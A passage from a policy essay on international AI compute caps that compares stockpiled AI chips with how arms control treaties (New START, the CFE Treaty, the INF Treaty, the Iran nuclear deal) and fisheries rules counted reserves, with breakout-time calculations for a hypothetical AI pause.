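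Gan presents these figures as an illustration, not as estimates of what any country could do. The growth rate is also on the high side, since Epoch AI's figure of 2.5 times a year means doubling roughly every nine months. Growth in computing power and the cost of monitoring are the two inputs that most affect how long Gan's agreement lasts, so it would last noticeably longer if growth were slower. If a cap on capacity stopped the growth, it would remove the main cause of the decline.

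An overhang is capacity that builds up while its use is restricted and that its owners can use all at once when the restriction ends. The essay *five counterintuitive insights from plan a* calls such computing power "dry tinder" and warns that it could make AI progress faster and more dangerous after a badly managed pause. Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, includes a pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040. If the world's stock of computing power grew by a factor of 2.5 each year during a five-year pause, it would be almost a hundred times larger at the end. Breakout time would then be very short, and so would the time between a lawful end to the pause and the first enormous training runs.

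### A pause defined by breakout time

An essay written shortly before the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi Jinping proposes using a minimum breakout time as the limit. The proposal is modeled on the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. Under the proposal, a skilled and well-funded team that started from the best permitted AI should need at least two to three years to build a dangerous one. A dangerous AI is one that could develop its own successors without human help, or help someone carry out a biological attack.

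The essay aims for three years because the estimate is so uncertain. If the actual time turned out to be a third of the target, a three-year target would still leave one year, while a one-year target would leave only four months. One year is the minimum because governments and international bodies are slow, and many hold their top-level meetings only once a year. The limits would also be adjustable. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority could order developers to delete the best permitted model and go back to a weaker one. If someone released a powerful model to the public, the authority could lower the number of chips each party may hold.

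The proposal allows negotiators to trade model capability against chips. In the essay's example, a pause that permits OpenAI's GPT-6 and N chips might have about the same breakout time as one that permits a less capable model, Anthropic's Fable 5.0, and 2N chips. This flexibility is attractive because a country that cares more about inference capacity than about having the best model could choose the less capable model and more chips. The proposal would also count a growing stockpile against its owner, which a plain cap on training runs would not.

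The exchange rate between better permitted models and fewer chips is harder to work out than the example suggests. Suppose the dangerous model is 10^26 FLOP away from the best permitted one. With a two-year target and 30 days of preparation, each party could hold about 4,100 chips. If the agreement allowed a better model that halved this distance, the limit under the breakout formula would fall to about 2,100. But with the diminishing returns that Gan assumes, halving the number of chips less than doubles the training time, so the limit would have to fall to about 1,000.

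This also doesn't allow for the possibility that the better model speeds up the remaining research, which is central to the essay's argument. Its author expects the step from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous AI to take less time than the step from 60% to 80%. Progress also speeds up in Gan's scenario, where AI takes 18 months to go from automating software work on AI to surpassing human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half takes three, partly because computing power has grown and partly because Gan assumes that AI makes research ten times as productive by the end. A pause halfway through the progress would therefore leave much less than half of the development time.

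The tenfold figure is an assumption, and the essay offers no measurement of its own. AI could plausibly speed up AI research, since it already does some of the programming, but the size of the speedup is much less certain because researchers would still have to wait for large experiments to finish. If the speedup is small, the essay's target is stricter than necessary, but if it is large, counting chips for a forbidden training run misses part of the danger. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could produce rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. Chips doing permitted inference could therefore shorten the breakout time without anyone reassigning them.

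The proposal also requires someone to identify the dangerous level, which is its weakest point. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities or can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it. Barnett sees no clear points of no return and thinks that governments may recognise a threshold only after passing it. The Iran deal's negotiators could at least estimate how much enriched uranium a bomb requires, whereas the drafters of an AI pause would have to estimate the distance to a level they cannot identify.

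The essay's answer to this is the safety margin between a three-year target and a one-year minimum. At the lowest rate of algorithmic progress in Barnett's range, a single year would use up that factor of three. At the highest rate, the margin would last about three months. The authority could tighten the limits, but only in response to progress it knew about.

The two-year minimum is also hard to reach by the essay's own estimates. The essay estimates that, at current rates, AI is one to two years from developing its successors without human help, and suggests deleting the weights of the strongest models, including GPT-6. Openly released models, which no one can recall, are six to eight months behind. Even if everyone complied, deletion would therefore move the starting point back by eight months at most, to between 18 and 32 months from danger. That reaches the minimum only on the more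 hopeful estimates, so the parties would probably have to give up chips as well. The essay does not say how many. To calculate the number, they would need to know C, the computation that separates the best permitted model from a dangerous one, and no one has a reliable way to estimate it.

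## How has arms control counted weapons held in reserve?

Arms control negotiators have faced the problem posed by Country B's warehouse before, with stored tanks and nuclear warheads. Three treaties that Washington and Moscow signed between 1987 and 2010 include five ways to treat a reserve. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished a whole class of missiles, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) limited tanks and other heavy equipment, and New START limited long-range nuclear weapons.

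| Treatment of the reserve | Example |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | Stored nuclear warheads under New START |
| Count it like weapons in service | Empty missile launchers under New START's limit of 800 |
| Give it a separate ceiling | At most 400 stored tanks in the Soviet Union's Odessa Military District, under the CFE Treaty |
| Restrict its return to service | 42 days' notice before tanks leave storage, under the CFE Treaty |
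| Destroy it | Stored and deployed missiles under the INF Treaty |

### New START counted launchers but not stored warheads

Article II of New START limited the United States and Russia to 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not (reproduced in NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*). A deployed missile is one in its launcher, which is the silo, vehicle or submarine tube that fires it.

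| Item | Deployed | In reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | Count towards 700 | No limit on number |
| Launchers | Count towards 800 | Count towards 800 |
| Bombers | Count towards 700 and 800 | Count towards 800 |
| Warheads | Count towards 1,550 | Do not count |

A spare missile is of little use without a launcher, so the limit on launchers indirectly restrained missiles too. Spare missiles were also monitored, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Each country could keep them only at certain kinds of site, such as storage and repair facilities, and had 30 days to complete any move between sites. The treaty's rules applied to a new land-based missile once it first left the factory, and to a new silo once builders first installed and closed its door. A chip cap that followed the missile rule would cover Country B's crated chips from the day they left the factory,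 while one that followed the silo rule would not cover them until B installed them.

When the limits took effect in 2018, Russia reported 527 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,444 warheads, and 779 launchers and bombers in total, according to *The New START Treaty* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Russia therefore had 252 launchers and bombers in reserve, far more than the gap of 100 between the limit of 700 deployed and the limit of 800 in total. Unlike a separate ceiling on reserves, a combined total lets a country hold more in reserve if it deploys less.

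Russia's foreign ministry disputed the American count, calling it illegitimate for the United States to stop counting some launchers and bombers it had converted. The ministry put the excess at 101, although the two groups that Sputnik lists, 56 submarine launchers and 41 B-52H bombers, add up to 97. Any counting rule that exempts converted equipment is open to this kind of dispute, because the other side has to believe that the owner can't easily reverse the conversion. AI chips with deliberately restricted connections could cause the same dispute.

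### Uploading, and what remains of the limits

The treaty counted the warheads a missile carried, not the number it could carry. If a country had 400 missiles, each with room for three warheads but loaded with one, they would count as 400 warheads. The country could triple that total without building a missile or a silo by fitting 800 more warheads from storage, which arms control specialists call uploading. It would break the limit on warheads only when the total on all its missiles and bombers passed 1,550.

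The United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 warheads, about 1,700 of them on missiles and bombers, according to expert estimates in Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). Each country could load at most the other 2,300 or so. The real number must be lower, because each added warhead needs a free place on a missile or bomber, and part of Russia's stock is probably shorter-range tactical weapons. The estimate of 1,700 is above New START's limit of 1,550 at least partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

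Ignoring stored warheads made the treaty easier to negotiate and inspect. Neither country had to destroy warheads or let inspectors count those in storage, yet both reduced the number they could fire at short notice. But both kept a reserve they could deploy if the limits ended. Either country could withdraw with three months' notice, and the treaty could last at most 15 years, including one extension.

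New START expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if Washington did the same, but Trump did not commit to this and wanted a new agreement that included China, which China rejected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The two countries did agree to resume high-level talks between their militaries. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After six months, the two countries were still not discussing a replacement, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

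In July, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva blamed New START's expiry on American readiness to use a "breakaway nuclear capability", according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026). The phrase is probably a translation of the Russian term for upload capacity. If so, within months of the treaty's expiry Moscow was complaining about a reserve that the treaty had not counted for 15 years. A government's explanation of why talks failed is, however, weak evidence of the cause. In November, Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping met at a summit in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, which is a shared aim rather than a limit (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026).

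With no binding limit left, any remaining restraint is voluntary and hard to check. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia halted its data exchanges in 2023. If either country has started to upload reserve warheads, the other would have to find out through its own intelligence.

### The CFE Treaty put tanks behind a fence

For ground weapons, the CFE Treaty set a limit on the total, including those in storage, and a lower limit on those in active units. The limits were the same for two groups of states, the 16 members of NATO and the six of the Warsaw Pact, and covered the area from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains. Each group could have 20,000 tanks, with at most 16,500 in active units, so a group with 16,500 active tanks could keep another 3,500 in storage. The treaty also set both limits for armoured combat vehicles (30,000 in total,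 27,300 active) and artillery (20,000 in total, 17,000 active). For combat aircraft and attack helicopters, it limited only the total.

A tank counted as inactive only if it was in a designated permanent storage site. Article X in FCDO's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), the official British text, required each site to have a continuous fence at least 1.5 metres high with no more than three gates for equipment. The site could not contain a firing range or a training area, and only guards, operators and maintenance staff could work there. The owner had to give the other parties the site's coordinates and the number of weapons of each type inside.

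The most useful provision for a chip cap may be the default rule that equipment stored outside a declared site counted against the limit on active equipment. To get the more lenient treatment, an owner therefore had to declare the site and accept its restrictions.

The treaty also slowed the return of stored equipment to service. An owner had to give 42 days' notice before removing equipment and normally had to put it back within another 42 days. Each group could have no more than 550 tanks removed from storage at once, apart from a small allowance for repairs. A group that used its full allowances could therefore lawfully have about 17,050 tanks outside storage, plus the few under repair. Anyone who saw many more than that would know something was wrong without having to work out what the tanks were for.

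Some equipment did not count, including weapons still in manufacture, weapons awaiting export and decommissioned weapons. The last exemption could easily have become a second reserve, so the negotiators limited it. A state could have up to 250 decommissioned items awaiting disposal, or 1% of its holdings if that was more, and no more than 200 of them could be tanks, armoured vehicles or artillery. If a state reported an unusually high number of exempt weapons in more than two annual reports in a row, the others could ask for an explanation. A chip cap would need similar rules for retired and unsold chips.

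Brent Scowcroft, President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, thought the treaty made a surprise attack on NATO virtually impossible. In remarks in the Los Angeles Times (1990), he said any Soviet attempt to rebuild its forces would be slow and conspicuous. This is an argument about breakout time, in which the treaty did not have to eliminate every spare tank as long as NATO had time to respond when the tanks returned to service.

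### The tanks beyond the Urals

The treaty's biggest problem arose before it was signed on 19 November 1990. Its limits applied only west of the Urals, and the Soviet Union had already moved more than 57,000 pieces of equipment out of that area. The extent of the move became clear on 18 November, when the parties exchanged data in Vienna. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, US officials told Bush that the Soviet figures were 20,000 to 40,000 items too low, including 6,000 to 11,000 tanks.

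Soviet diplomats replied that the army had sent 8,000 tanks to Asian divisions or to depots beyond the Urals, and had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 others. They also pointed out that the foreign minister had described the transfers in a letter to Washington in October. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks* confirms that the transfers broke no commitment. NATO still considered them contrary to the spirit of the talks.

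The Soviet Union moved more equipment than the treaty then required its side to eliminate. The Eastern group had 34,665 pieces to reduce, according to a later chapter of the FAS history. Adding the 57,000 pieces that the Soviet Union moved gives almost 92,000, close to the 100,000 that US officials had once expected it to destroy. The transfer may therefore have saved more than half of the equipment that the Eastern group would otherwise have had to eliminate.

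Avoiding destruction of the equipment was only one of the Soviet Union's motives for moving it before the limits applied, according to a congressional committee's account in FAS's *The CFE Treaty*. The Soviet Union was also carrying out cuts it had announced itself, and it had agreed with several countries in Central and Eastern Europe to withdraw its troops. These other motives make the case harder to use as a warning. A party that moves equipment before a limit applies may have a legitimate reason, and other governments cannot easily tell its motives apart.

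The transfer still made the equipment that escaped destruction less of a threat to NATO, because a tank in Siberia would need a long rail journey to reach Germany.

The Soviet Union also tried to exempt equipment without moving it. It reassigned three army divisions to the naval infantry and created new coastal defence forces, then claimed that the treaty did not cover naval units. The claim affected 933 tanks. In June 1991, Moscow gave way and agreed, in a legally binding statement, to reduce its other forces to make room for the naval units within its limits, and to cut 933 more tanks than its existing figures required. It also agreed that, with a few specified exceptions, all land-based equipment of the relevant types would count "irrespective of assignment". An AI agreement that covered companies but not armed forces, or training centres but not inference centres, would create a similar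 temptation to relabel data centres.

The equipment beyond the Urals was harder to recover. In a separate statement of 14 June 1991 (FAS, *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, 1991), Moscow promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured combat vehicles and 7,000 pieces of artillery there by 1995. Those 14,500 pieces were about a quarter of what it had moved. Russia missed the deadline, received an extension to 2000, and announced twelve years after the promise that it had met its commitment on tanks. Some had decayed in the open by then. Under the revised arrangement, according to another part of the FAS history, Russia would show foreign experts the tanks left outdoors with their hatches and engine covers open before scrapping them.

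NATO thus got some of the reserve back under control, but it had to delay ratification and negotiate again. Drafters who expect parties to stockpile chips before a cap takes effect could avoid this by setting an earlier date for the count.

### The INF Treaty destroyed the reserve

The INF Treaty is the simplest of the three because it set the limit at zero. Article IV required each country to eliminate all its intermediate-range missiles, deployed and non-deployed, within three years, along with their launchers and support equipment (Reagan Library, 1987). According to the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, an intermediate-range missile was deployed if it was inside a deployment area and non-deployed if it was anywhere else.

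The treaty required the parties to take shorter-range missiles out of service first and destroy them later. They had 90 days to move the deployed missiles and all the launchers to elimination facilities, and 18 months to destroy them, according to the text in the Los Angeles Times (1987). The missiles were therefore out of service for most of the time before they were destroyed. A chip agreement could follow the same order, with chips first stored under seal and later destroyed.

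A limit of zero is also easier to enforce once the deadline has passed, because a single forbidden missile is a violation regardless of how many others there are or whether it is in reserve. Under New START, finding one extra missile in a depot did not prove a violation.

The INF Treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal in a dispute over a Russian cruise missile. *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) covers that dispute. Neither country could redeploy the missiles it had destroyed, so rebuilding a force meant making new ones. By contrast, when New START expired in 2026, the warheads it had left out of its count still existed. Destruction gives the most lasting protection of the five approaches, but it leaves countries able to manufacture replacements.

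### Where chips differ from tanks and warheads

Tanks earn their owners nothing in peacetime, whether stored or active, but a chip can earn rent every hour. If the world had put 17.5% of its AI chips in storage at the end of 2025, the same share as the CFE Treaty's 3,500 stored tanks out of 20,000, about 3.5 million H100-equivalents would have been out of use. At $2 an hour each, their owners would have given up as much as $60 billion a year. Two years of rent at that rate roughly equals the price of a chip. Governments could require such a reserve, but companies would press hard to use it, and a treaty that let them run inference on it would lose the benefit of keeping those chips in storage.

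In the CFE Treaty, the reserve was the equipment outside active units, and it was the less urgent threat. The largest reserve of AI computing power, however, is probably the inference chips already in use. Under the treaty's default rule, those chips would count as active. That seems right for breakout time, but it would put most of the world's commercial computing under the cap.

The time limits would need to change as well. If Country B had a powered hall ready for its 90,000 spare chips and could lawfully take them all out of storage for 42 days, they could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation, enough for the forbidden run. The limit on simultaneous removals would be much more effective. The CFE Treaty let each group take out 550 of its 3,500 stored tanks at a time, or about 16%. The same share of B's spare chips could perform only a fifth of the forbidden total in 42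 days.

Distance gave NATO some protection from the tanks beyond the Urals, but it would give very little protection from chips. A government could move chips to a country outside an agreement, train a model there, and then copy the weights home in hours. A chip treaty with a geographical boundary would therefore be weaker than the CFE Treaty, even if the parties had moved no chips out before signing.

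Chips also lose their commercial value much faster than warheads lose their military value. If the world's stock of computing power kept growing 2.5-fold each year, a reserve that started at 17.5% of the total would be about 1% of it after three years. That gives private owners another reason not to store chips for long.

A chip that has lost most of its market value still performs as many operations as before, and better algorithms would make those operations more useful for a forbidden training run. A cap that stopped new chip production would also slow the loss of value, because owners could no longer buy faster replacements. Negotiators could not count on old chips to become harmless in storage, as some Soviet tanks did.

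## How has arms control counted the capacity to make weapons?

An idle chip is more like a machine for making a weapon's ingredients than like a stored tank, which is already a weapon. Negotiators have had to decide how to count such machines too. Nuclear latency means having the material, equipment and skill to build a nuclear weapon without having built one. Researchers usually test for it by asking whether a country can enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, because getting the explosive material is the hardest step.

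*Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts 32 countries that have had this ability at some time. Ten built weapons, another 17 had weapons programmes at some point, and five only ever had civilian programmes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permits peaceful enrichment, so a country can legally get most of the way to a bomb.

### The limits in the Iran deal

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel enriched to 3% to 5%, and bombs need about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share of uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas, and the same machines can make both reactor fuel and bomb material.

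In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The deal was called the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (JCPOA). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN system's nuclear inspectorate, was to verify Iran's compliance. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in *Resolution 2231* (2015). The limits in the table come from the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*.

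| | Before the deal | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | Up to 20%, until an interim deal in 2013 | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Enrichment sites | Natanz and Fordow | Natanz only | 15 years |

Iran also had to dismantle more than 13,000 surplus centrifuges and store them under IAEA monitoring. It agreed to ship its surplus uranium abroad, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

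### How the limits added up to a year

In the Iran debate, breakout time meant the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It did not include the time needed to turn that uranium into a weapon. Before the negotiations, breakout time was 2 to 3 months, and under the deal it was 12 months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021).

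A simplified calculation shows where the extra months came from. It has the same form as the one for chips, with the work still to be done divided by the rate of doing it:

breakout time = separative work still needed / (number of centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year)

Separative work is the standard measure of enrichment effort. The IAEA's benchmark for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235. Producing that much at weapons grade takes about 5,400 units of separative work from natural uranium, but only about 1,500 from uranium already enriched to 3.67%. The permitted 300 kg would be enough for about a quarter of a bomb, so a party that started with it would need about 4,400 units to make a whole one. The IR-1, Iran's oldest type of centrifuge, performs roughly 0.9 units a year.

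About 10,000 of Iran's centrifuges were enriching before the deal, and the rest were installed but idle. At Fordow, 700 of about 3,000 were enriching, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*.

| Centrifuges enriching | Low-enriched uranium in stock | Approximate breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 kg | 2 months |
| 5,060 | 10,000 kg | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 300 kg | 6 months |
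| 5,060 | 300 kg | 12 months |

The first and last rows are closer to the official figures than I would expect from such a rough method, which ignores the time needed to reconnect the machines for higher enrichment. The rows show that neither limit would have been enough alone. Halving the number of working centrifuges doubled breakout time, and removing the stock tripled it.

The limit on enrichment level stopped Iran from stockpiling uranium that needed little further work to reach weapons grade. Uranium enriched to 3.67% has already had almost three quarters of the work that weapons-grade uranium needs, and uranium at 60% has had about 99%. With enough uranium at 60%, the 5,060 permitted centrifuges could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in less than a week.

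The one-year breakout time also depended on what happened to the 13,000 surplus machines. Breakout would have taken a little over three months if Iran could have restarted them immediately, and about seven and a half months if restarting them took six. The deal therefore made the reserve slow to use. Iran could take machines out of storage only to replace others, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015). It also had to remove the pipework connecting them, which the IAEA would keep under surveillance, according to Senator Manchin's office's *Overview of the Iran Deal*.

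An agreement on chips could copy this by requiring network equipment and power supplies to be stored separately from the chips. An owner who wanted to use the reserve would then have to rebuild the cluster, preferably in view of inspectors.

### Disputes over the estimate, and the end of the deal

The Bipartisan Policy Center's early *Iran Deal Analysis* pointed out that it was unclear whether Iran would store the reserve machines at Natanz or elsewhere, and whether it would take them apart or only disconnect them.

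Critics including David Albright, a former weapons inspector, worried most about some 1,000 stored centrifuges of a newer type, the IR-2m. Each was perhaps three to five times as powerful as an IR-1. If each was four times as powerful, they would have added almost 80% to Iran's working capacity, although they made up less than a tenth of the machines in storage. If Iran had started them at once, breakout would have taken six or seven months. The negotiators had partly allowed for such differences by letting Iran, in later years, replace IR-1s with newer machines of the same total capacity. H100-equivalents compare chips by capacity in the same way.

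People also disagreed about whether breakout time was the right measure. Building a usable weapon takes longer than the breakout time, so the one-year estimate could understate how long other governments had to respond. But the estimate covered only known sites, and a secret plant could have left them much less time. President Obama acknowledged in 2015 that breakout time could shrink almost to zero after about 13 years, as the limits on centrifuges expired.

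The deal did not last that long. Inspectors had confirmed by January 2016 that Iran had made the required cuts, but Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year and took some advanced centrifuges out of storage. By December 2020 its breakout time had fallen to 3 or 4 months, according to the Arms Control Association's 2021 factsheet. Iran started enriching to 60% in 2021, and in February 2023 a senior American defence official put its breakout time at about 12 days.

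Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025. Afterwards, inspectors could not verify the location of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. That September, Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions through the 2015 nuclear deal's "snapback" procedure, which no country could veto. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. By 2026 none of the deal's limits was operating.

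### Should a production ban cover existing stocks?

Disagreement over whether to count existing stocks or only future production has held up another nuclear agreement, the fissile material cut-off treaty, for three decades. The treaty would ban the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons. The UN General Assembly called for it in 1993, and the task of negotiating it went to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva.

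In March 1995 Gerald Shannon, a Canadian diplomat, found wording the Conference could agree on. The Shannon mandate provided for talks on banning production, and Shannon noted in his report that delegations could still raise existing stocks once negotiations began. This let countries with opposite aims accept the same mandate, but it only postponed their argument over stocks.

The United States, Russia, Britain and France, which have large stocks and have stopped producing material for weapons, want the treaty to cover only future production. China also resists including stocks, but has never formally declared a halt to production. India supports a ban on future production but continues to produce, and Israel has been reluctant to commit to any version.

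Pakistan wants existing stocks included. It argues that a ban on new production alone would make India's advantage permanent, and it counts the plutonium India has separated from power-reactor fuel as part of that advantage. Its opposition to such a ban hardened after 2008, when nuclear suppliers exempted India from their trade restrictions. India could then import fuel for its civilian reactors and keep more of its own uranium for weapons. Egypt and several other countries without nuclear weapons also want stocks covered, because a ban on new production alone would not reduce anyone's arsenal.

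The Conference works by consensus, so one member can stop it. A negotiating committee met briefly in 1998 without result. In 2009 the members adopted a work programme that included the treaty, but Pakistan blocked them from carrying out the programme. Brazil suggested a compromise in 2010, with one protocol for future production and another for existing material, but the deadlock continued.

A freeze on new AI chips would put Country A in Pakistan's position, and A would have good reason to refuse one unless it also counted B's crated chips. A's disadvantage would be less permanent than Pakistan's, since highly enriched uranium lasts for millions of years and chips eventually fail. But that would probably not reassure A if B could complete the forbidden run in only a few weeks.

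### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is much stricter about factories. Members had to declare any factory they had used to make chemical weapons at any time since 1946, even if it had been idle for decades. They had to stop weapons production at once, close the factories within 90 days and destroy them within ten years. With the other members' approval, a country could convert a factory to peaceful use instead, but inspectors could keep visiting it for ten years. Fourteen countries declared 97 factories, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23.

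Ordinary chemical factories can also make ingredients for weapons, but destroying them all would have been impractical. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead requires members to declare many of these factories and open them to inspection, without capping their capacity. It caps only the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, for research, medicine and protection.

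For other toxic chemicals, the convention has a more flexible rule that would suit chips quite well. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Suppose Country B said its 90,000 crated chips were spares for the 10,000 it uses. If 5% of the working chips failed each year, B would need 500 spares a year, and the stored chips would last 180 years. Inspectors could reject this explanation without proving that B planned a forbidden run.

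The rule would work less well for inference. Demand for AI services is large and uncertain, so a cloud company could give a plausible commercial reason for owning almost any number of chips. The parties would still need to limit total capacity if they wanted a minimum breakout time.

### Does latency deter, provoke or give bargaining power?

Studies of nuclear latency, the unused capacity to build a bomb, can help show whether that capacity affects other countries before its owner decides to use it, but their results depend heavily on how researchers measure latency. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, criticised political scientists for using misleading measures and others for exaggerating how many countries could build a bomb quickly. One earlier index gave Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela its highest score for 2001, although none of them could make the explosive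 material for a bomb.

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) measured nuclear latency, the capacity to make nuclear weapons, by counting enrichment and reprocessing plants. They found 241 plants in 31 countries between 1939 and 2012. They then examined pairs of states in each year from 1945 to 2000 to see which states started military disputes. A state with latency was nearly 40% less likely to be the target of a dispute, holding other factors at their average values. States with latency also seemed 77% more likely to start disputes, but this result disappeared once Fuhrmann and Tkach accounted for active weapons programmes.

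They call the findings preliminary, and the correlation could have other causes. They also counted countries as latent whether they had industrial plants or only a single laboratory one.

Two years later, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, Mehta and Whitlark reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They looked at violent disputes rather than all military disputes and found that latency gave states no significant protection. They also found that latent states were more likely to face American sanctions. They predicted that latency would do Iran's economy and security more harm than good after the JCPOA. The 2025 bombing of Iran fits that prediction, although by then Iran had gone far beyond the deal's limits.

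The owner's apparent intentions may explain part of the disagreement. In *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) studied pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010 and used their votes at the United Nations to measure how similar their foreign policies were. When one rival became latent without racing for a bomb, similarity rose by 8% to 12% over at least the next six years. When the latent state was racing for a bomb, similarity fell by 10% to 32%. Restrained states also had fewer international crises, while racing states faced a significant risk of preventive attack.

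This is better evidence than a simple comparison of latent and non-latent states, because Fuhrmann compared changes over time and matched similar cases. But a researcher has to judge whether a programme was restrained, and governments at the time may have judged it differently. Voting similarly at the UN is also very different from being at peace.

Fuhrmann argues in the chapter *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* that an unarmed state can threaten to build a bomb, threaten to build and use one later in a war, or leave its enemies unsure whether it already has one. During the 1991 Gulf War, for example, the American commander worried that Iraq might have a nuclear device, though it had none. Fuhrmann (2026) says in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* that such threats work best when the stakes are high and the state can make the explosive material but convinces others that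 it is not rushing to arm.

Countries can also use latency to bargain for concessions. In the early 1990s North Korea threatened to produce plutonium unless it received energy assistance, and in 2003 Libya gave up its centrifuges for relief from sanctions. Volpe (2017) argues in *Atomic Leverage* that this kind of bargaining has a "sweet spot". A country with too little capacity cannot make a credible threat, and one that is too close to a bomb cannot easily convince others that it will stop in return for concessions. He uses case studies of South Korea, Japan and North Korea to place the best bargaining position around the point where a country can produce explosive material. Three cases make the idea plausible but do not show how often such threats succeed. Volpe (2023) acknowledges in *Leveraging Latency* that the strategy failed for many states.

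If unused chips had similar effects, Country B could gain concessions from A without unpacking them, and a cap on use would not prevent this. B's behaviour would matter as well as its holdings. A declared reserve under seal might cause little alarm, while the same chips in a secret, fully powered hall might lead A to start its own forbidden run or attack the site.

### Where centrifuges are a poor model for chips

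Everyone understands what a bomb does, but a government that threatens to train a forbidden model may not know what the model could do, so other governments would have more trouble deciding how much to concede. States, or companies they closely control, also hold most of the capacity to build nuclear weapons. Private companies own most AI chips and have commercial reasons to expand, so a growing stock of chips would be weaker evidence of a government's intentions.

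Centrifuges were a good thing to limit partly because Iran could import reactor fuel and so meet its civilian needs with few centrifuges. A country could similarly buy AI services from abroad instead of owning chips, but it would then depend on a foreign supplier for much more than electricity.

The closest AI counterpart to Iran's low-enriched uranium is probably a trained model, because its weights contain the results of computation already done. Inspectors can weigh uranium and watch it leave the country, but they would have no comparable way to know that a developer who handed over a model's weights had not kept a copy.

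## How do limits on fishing, emissions and oil treat unused capacity?

The companies that own most AI chips would consider profit when responding to a cap, as do the owners that natural resource regulators have dealt with for decades. A boat owner with spare fishing days or a power company with leftover emission permits holds something that may be worth more later. Regulators have frozen such reserves, let owners save them, left them out of the count, or counted only the part that could be used soon.

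### Fishing days that nobody used

Most commercial boats that fished off New England for groundfish (cod, haddock, flounder and other fish that live near the sea floor) had a yearly allocation of days at sea. Owners didn't have to use all their days, and fisheries managers call the unused days latent effort. Latent effort does no harm while the boats stay in port, but owners have the most reason to return to fishing when fish are plentiful again. A fleet could then undo a recovery without anyone breaking a rule or getting a new permit.

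The National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), the federal regulator, tackled this in a reform that took effect on 1 May 2004. Under NMFS's *Magnuson-Stevens Fishery Conservation and Management Act Provisions* (2004), each boat got a baseline equal to the most days it had fished in any one year from 1996 to 2001. A year counted only if the boat had landed at least 5,000 pounds of groundfish, and the baseline could not exceed the boat's existing allocation. NMFS then sorted the days into three categories:

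- Category A was 60% of the baseline, and owners could use these days to fish for any groundfish stock.
- Category B was the other 40%, for use only in special programmes aimed at healthier stocks.
- Category C was the rest of the boat's 2001 allocation, and owners could not use it at all.

The effect on three boats that each had 88 days in 2001 would have been very different:

| Most days fished in a qualifying year | Category A | Category B | Category C |
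|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 53 | 35 | 0 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 38 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 88 |

Category C days were frozen but not cancelled. If stocks recovered, NMFS would turn all the B days into A days before it released any C days. Selling C days was hardly worthwhile, because a permanent transfer cut them by 90%, compared with 40% for A and B days, and the seller's boat had to leave all commercial fishing. A buyer of the 38 frozen days in the table would have received about four.

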